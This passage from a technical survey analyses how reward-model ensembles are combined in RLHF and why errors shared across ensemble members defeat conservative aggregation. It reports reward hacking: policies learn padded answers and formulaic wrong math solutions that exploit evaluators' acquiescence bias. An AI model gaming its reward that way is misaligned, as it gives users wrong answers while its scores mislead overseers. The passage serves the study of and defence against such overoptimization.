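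A lower exponent would address the problem. On a scale where (1, 1, 1) scores 1, the wrong but tidy answer scores 0.67 under the average, 0.44 at p = 0.5 and 0 at p = 0. But at or below p = 0, a correct answer in the wrong format also scores 0. The training method compares several answers to the same problem, so if none satisfies all three requirements, they all tie and the policy learns nothing from that problem. An exponent somewhat above 0 would avoid these ties. Yuan and colleagues did not test power means.

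Their changing weights resemble a power mean of expected rewards in that both give more weight to a reward whose average is low. But the rewards for a single response are still added together, so the tidy wrong answer can still earn some reward.

These results don't carry over to a reward-model ensemble. Correctness, format and length are different qualities, and a good answer needs all of them. Ensemble members all estimate the same quality, so if one scores a response 0 and another scores it 1, the 0 may be wrong.

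### The exponents between the average and the minimum

Literature searches found no experiment that varies p or α across a reward-model ensemble while holding everything else fixed. Hahami and colleagues propose the exponential mean for ensembles on theoretical grounds. Most of the evidence concerns the two ends of the range, the average and the minimum, and a few penalties for spread.

Coste and colleagues came closest to testing intermediate exponents when they varied λ, the strength of the variance penalty. When scores are close together, the penalty behaves like an exponential mean with α = −2λ. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses the variance penalty as a baseline and, following Coste and colleagues' recommendations, chooses λ from 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01. These values correspond to α = −1, −0.2 and −0.02.

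Coste and colleagues found that most reasonable values of λ worked well, and that λ may need no tuning. If the exponential mean behaves the same way, a little caution would bring most of the benefit and the exact value of α would matter little. But the two rules give different results when one or two models give much lower scores than the rest, and the choice of rule matters most in those cases. Coste and colleagues' result also comes from the setting with synthetic labels, which may have favoured caution.

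Later studies mostly test a new method against one or two fixed rules. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), for instance, uses reward models with 8 billion parameters, and its baselines include an ensemble and a model with several output layers that uses the lowest score. Such comparisons can show that a new method beats the minimum, but not whether a milder exponent would also beat it.

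For best-of-n, the missing experiment would take little compute. Coste and colleagues needed about 700 GPU hours to generate 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and score them. Once researchers have stored every model's score for every answer, trying another α takes only arithmetic. They could run the same calculation on fine-tuning and pretraining ensembles, and on labels with random or human errors, to see whether the best α changes. Reinforcement learning would need a new training run for each α.

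## Errors that every ensemble member shares

Conservative rules give more weight to the models that score a response lowest. If every model overrates the response, even the lowest score is too high. Several faults in the earlier experiments were of this kind, including the needless lists that most of the reward models scored highly.

### Why changing the exponent doesn't help

Suppose every model overrates a response by the same amount h, so that it gives r_i + h instead of r_i. The average then rises by h. The minimum also rises by h, because adding the same number to every score leaves the same model lowest. For the exponential mean with α ≠ 0,

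(1/α) log Σ w_i exp(α(r_i + h)) = (1/α) log[exp(αh) Σ w_i exp(α r_i)] = h + (1/α) log Σ w_i exp(α r_i).

If every model's score is too high by h, the combined reward is also too high by exactly h, whatever the value of α. A penalty for spread doesn't help, because the variance of the scores stays the same. The imaginary adversary who shifts our beliefs between models doesn't help either, because all the models have the same error.

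If every model instead multiplies the true value by the same factor c, every power mean rises by that factor:

M_p(cu) = (Σ w_i c^p u_i^p)^(1/p) = c M_p(u).

When the models all add h, a power mean with p < 1 rises by at least h. Its rate of increase when all the scores rise together is the sum of the marginal weights,

Σ w_i (u_i / M_p)^(p−1) = (M_(p−1) / M_p)^(p−1).

When an error adds the same small amount to every score, a power mean with p < 1 rises by (M_(p−1) / M_p)^(p−1) times that amount. This factor is at least 1, because M_(p−1) is never above M_p and the exponent p − 1 is negative. For example, the geometric mean of (8, 8, 8, 3) is 6.26. Adding 2 to every score raises it to 8.41, an increase of 2.15.

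A shared error does no harm if it is the same for every response to a prompt, since the ranking doesn't change. It matters when some responses benefit more than others. Suppose three models would accurately score a concise answer (6, 5, 5) and a padded one (5, 4, 4), but each model gives the padded answer 2 extra points for its length. The padded answer now scores (7, 6, 6), so every model ranks it first, and so does every monotonic rule for combining their scores.

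### Shared error and disagreement

In practice, models share only part of their errors. Afrin and Shihab analyse a simple case in which model j's error on a response is c + u_j. Here c is the shared part and u_j is the model's own part, and all the parts are independent with an average of zero. With J models, the error of the average score has variance

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the J scores, is

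(J − 1)/J × Var(u).

Adding models shrinks the contribution of their own errors but leaves Var(c) untouched. Disagreement doesn't depend on c at all.

If five models each have an error variance of 1 and share 0.9 of that variance, their average score has an error variance of 0.92 and their expected disagreement is 0.08. If they share none of it, the average has an error variance of 0.2 and the expected disagreement is 0.8. The second ensemble disagrees ten times as much, but its average is far more accurate. Within a single ensemble, disagreement can still help identify responses that some members overrate, but agreement doesn't show that a response is good.

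If ρ is the correlation between two models' errors, J models are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This effective ensemble size comes from work on survey sampling by the statistician Leslie Kish. For J = 5 and ρ = 0.5 it is 5/3, or 1.67. As J grows it approaches 1/ρ, so with this correlation no ensemble is worth more than two independent models.

| Correlation ρ | 5 models | 20 models | Upper limit |
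|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | none |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3.48 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.90 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.31 | 1.33 |

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) show how the limit affects accuracy on questions with two possible answers, assuming that each model's evidence for the correct answer follows a normal distribution. If each model is right 84% of the time, an ensemble of five with independent errors is right 98.7% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ensemble is right 90.2% of the time, and adding more models cannot raise its accuracy above 92.1%.

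### How much real models share

Afrin and Shihab estimated that an ensemble of four reward models from three families had an effective size of only about 1.5. But they measured errors against another reward model, which may have made the shared part of the errors look larger than it was.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared the judgments of nine language models with human labels. The models came from seven families and included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the majority choice of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. At that correlation, any number of judges would be worth at most about 2.6 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs,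 whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, more sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between majority voting and independent judges, even with access to the correct labels. In one of those datasets, the judges chose the better of two responses, which is close to what a reward model does, and the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones.

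More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%.

### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Write each model's score for a response y as r_j(y) = q(y) + e_j(y), where q is the true quality and e_j is the model's error. Choose any function h(y) and define

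q′(y) = q(y) + h(y) and e_j′(y) = e_j(y) − h(y).

Then q′(y) + e_j′(y) = q(y) + e_j(y), so every model gives every response the same score in both cases. The average, the minimum, the disagreement and anything else we calculate from the scores are also the same, so we can't tell from the scores whether q or q′ is the true quality.

Suppose three models all score a long answer 7 and a short one 5. The long answer may be better by 2 points, or its true quality may be 4 and all three models may overrate it by 3. To tell which, we need either evidence from outside the ensemble or an assumption about how the errors behave. Collecting more scores from the ensemble doesn't help, because the same ambiguity arises with any number of models and responses.

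### Searching among K responses

A shared error does more damage when a search looks for responses with high scores. Afrin and Shihab bound this damage for best-of-n, writing K for the number of candidates. Let z_k be the error in the ensemble's average score for candidate k. Assume that these errors have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with mean zero and variance v. For any λ > 0,

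E[max z_k] ≤ (1/λ) log Σ E[exp(λ z_k)] ≤ (log K)/λ + λv/2.

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log K / v), which gives

E[max z_k] ≤ √(2v log K).

Apart from any constant for the prompt, the selected response's score therefore overstates its quality by at most this much on average. The expected loss of quality compared with the best candidate is at most twice this bound. A worse candidate can win only if its error exceeds the best candidate's by at least the difference in their quality, so that difference can't be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest errors.

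Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, the correlation between models' errors is 0.5, and K = 1,000. The bound on the overstatement is 3.72 with one model, 2.88 with five, and still 2.63 with an unlimited number. When K is large, log K is close to the KL divergence of best-of-n, so the bound grows roughly in proportion to the square root of that divergence, which is the distance d in the earlier overoptimization curves.

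Afrin and Shihab checked the bounds in simulations with 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and K. The overstatement never exceeded 56% of its bound, and the loss of quality never exceeded 12% of its bound. The bounds are therefore quite loose, even for errors that fit the assumptions. They also cover only searches in which the errors keep the same limited tails. Reinforcement learning may break that condition by moving the policy towards responses with increasingly large shared errors.

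A test on real models used five reward models to choose among 32 answers that a small language model wrote for each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. The minimum and a penalty for disagreement each selected a correct answer for 13 problems, the average for 12, and the best single reward model for 9. CARE, which tries to separate quality from shared influences by assuming a particular structure for the scores, selected a correct answer for 11. None of these rules differed reliably from the average, but with so few correct answers, the test could have missed a modest advantage for one of them.

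Using more models helped a little. Ensembles of five selected correct answers about 3 percentage points more often than single models did on average. But a less inflated score doesn't necessarily mean a much better choice of response. In a separate test with two answer-writing models, going from one reward model to four reduced the overstatement in the scores by 33% and 46%, but reduced the loss of quality by only 10% and 16%.

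### When averaging reaches the true reward

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a more optimistic result about the average. Their Theorem 3 applies to J reward models drawn independently from the same distribution, such as separate training runs. It compares the best policy for their average score with the best policy for the true reward r*, using the same KL penalty. As J grows, the first policy's expected true reward approaches the second's. The bound on the gap shrinks as 1/√J, so using four times as many models halves it.

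The proof first shows that the gap is at most a constant times the typical error of the average score, measured on the starting model's responses. Averaging independent errors then reduces this typical error in proportion to 1/√J. But the theorem also assumes that

E[r_i(x, y)] = r*(x, y)

for every prompt and response. On average over all possible training runs, the reward models must be exactly right. In Afrin and Shihab's terms, this sets the shared part c to zero.

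If every run overrates a response by h, the average converges to r* + h instead. Training with a KL penalty of strength τ then makes the response's relative probability too high by a factor of exp(h/τ). With h = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the factor is about 148, and adding more models doesn't change it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and leave systematic bias to future work. The assumption is a reasonable approximation when errors come from chance differences between training runs, but not when annotators favour long answers.

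### Four evaluators and the same wrong answers

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* shows how a policy can find errors that different models share. In the experiment from the previous section, four evaluators judged solutions to math problems, and their combined reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

The policy at first learned real mathematics, improving from about 30% accuracy to more than 90% with itself as the only evaluator. After much more training, its solutions became formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or declaring it the only logical conclusion without a valid argument. Such phrases seem to have exploited acquiescence bias, a tendency to answer "yes" when asked whether something is correct.

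When the researchers added the three other evaluators, the policy found similar templates that most evaluators approved, even though the solutions were wrong. Not every evaluator approved, so some of this error may have been visible as disagreement.

### Values that every candidate omits

The same problem arises when an AI system must act without knowing which utility function is right. In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Stuart Armstrong compares maximizing the probability-weighted average of the candidate utility functions with maximizing their minimum. Neither method protects a value that all the candidates omit.

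Suppose the candidates depend on economic output and human survival in different ways, but none depends on happiness. Two outcomes that differ only in happiness then get the same utility from every candidate, and any function of those utilities scores them equally. A system that maximizes such a function will give up any amount of happiness for the smallest gain in the other two. Lowering the exponent changes how the system trades off the candidates, but the result still doesn't depend on happiness.

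Armstrong prefers the average when the candidates include all the important variables and we are unsure only which of them matter and how. Suppose the world has a trillion trillion features, exactly one of which is essential, and we don't know which. The minimum treats the loss of any feature as if that feature were certainly essential, while the average weights the loss by the one in a trillion trillion chance that it is. If one feature is already lost, maximizing the minimum would also mean sacrificing almost everything else for a tiny chance of restoring it. Armstrong argues more generally that any good reason for using the minimum is information we could build into the average, though he says he hasn't fully proved this.

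A reader of the post objected that if we are driving across a minefield and an opponent has placed the mines where we are most likely to drive, it makes sense to plan for the worst arrangement. This objection partly applies to reward models, because training searches for responses that the models overrate. But planning for the worst case only helps if the cases we consider include the one we face. If every reward model overrates a response, the minimum of their scores is also too high.

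*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, an earlier criticism of Armstrong's approach, gives reasons to doubt that averaging is safe even when the true utility function is among those averaged. Averaging several imperfect functions gives another imperfect function, which may also fail under strong optimization. The weight on the true function sets the rate at which the system trades it off against the others. If this weight is below one half, the best outcome for the average could be the worst one for the true function.

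Armstrong replied that this happens only if true utility is roughly linear in resources. If true utility drops steeply when an important feature disappears, the average will also drop steeply and discourage such losses. This is an argument for something like a low exponent across the features within each utility function, and the candidate functions can still be combined with a plain average. Somebody must still have listed the important features.

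### Different pretraining and outside checks

Training the ensemble members from different starting models can reduce the error they share. For five models, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the effective size from 1.67 to 2.5. If the correlation remains at 0.5, the effective size stays below 2 no matter how many similar models are added.

Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with different pretraining often chose different responses. Two of them disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. But they all learned from the same preference labels and could still make the same mistakes on unfamiliar responses. Ensembles tend to represent uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. A policy can therefore move into a region where every model extrapolates wrongly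 in the same direction.

The benefit also depends on the task. When the reward measured only factual consistency, ensembles gave small improvements, and pretraining their members differently mattered little. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a summary could score well with every reward model simply by being short.

Outside checks supply information that the ensemble's scores lack. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* gave the evaluator the correct answers to a small share of the problems. Accuracy remained stable during long training when that share was 10%, and declined only slightly when it was 1%. The policy was never shown which problems these were, so it couldn't use empty arguments only on the others. This remedy is unusually easy to apply to school mathematics, because correct answers are short and unambiguous.

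Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino use a small set of responses with known quality to choose how much weight each model gets. This can reduce the influence of an unreliable model, and a negative weight can even reverse one that is usually wrong. It can't remove an error that all the models share, because

Σ w_i (q + h) = (Σ w_i) q + (Σ w_i) h.

Any weights that cancel the shared error h also cancel the quality q. To correct h, we have to use the known answers to measure the error itself, for instance by checking how much the ensemble overrates long responses.

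The outside measure has errors too. If it overstates a response's quality by η, then every model's estimated error is too low by η, which looks like an error they share. In one of Afrin and Shihab's simulations, the average score had an error variance of 0.625, but the estimate from a noisy measure was 1.63. Adding a second measure with independent errors let them estimate the variance almost exactly, by multiplying the two estimates of each error and averaging the products.

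Independent measures are hard to find. Two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics answers and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so they tended to rank open-ended answers in opposite orders. Where available, a program that checks answers or careful human judgement is a better outside measure than another reward model.

### KL limits and fresh labels

A KL penalty limits how strongly the policy responds to a shared error but doesn't correct the error. It limits the response to a real improvement of the same size just as much, so a stronger penalty also prevents the policy from learning good behaviour. Eisenstein and colleagues add that annotators have often judged responses from a different model, and then staying near the starting model doesn't keep the policy where the reward models are reliable.

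How well the penalty works also depends on how common extreme errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, where very large errors are extremely rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are less rare. The best policy can reach arbitrarily high quality as the penalty weakens if errors are light-tailed, but if they are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the starting model.

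Suppose the starting model gives a certain response with a probability of one in a million, and every reward model overrates that response by 1,000 points. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average reward by about 10, even though the other 99% of its answers are no better. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.08, which is a small change.

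Kwa and colleagues examined the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed error. This is reassuring, but they warn that other sources of reward may have heavy tails. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, quality peaked and then fell, so light tails evidently don't prevent ordinary overoptimization. Errors that depend on the type of response, or policies that training hasn't fully optimized, might explain the decline.

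Fresh labels can correct some shared errors. Once a policy has started to exploit the reward models, annotators compare its new responses, and developers retrain the reward models on the results. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this process. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts in place of annotators. The reward models had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million.

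Overoptimization tended to decrease from round to round, though for most versions of the method the gains diminished after the third round. Training on the comparisons from all rounds worked much better than the alternatives, such as using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original model each time was also safer, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Every version still overoptimized slightly after four rounds, including those that took the average or the minimum over the reward models from all rounds.

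The labels in this simulation came from the gold model, so every round supplied correct information about the new responses. Human annotators who slightly favour longer answers would repeat that bias in each round, and the retrained reward models would learn it again.
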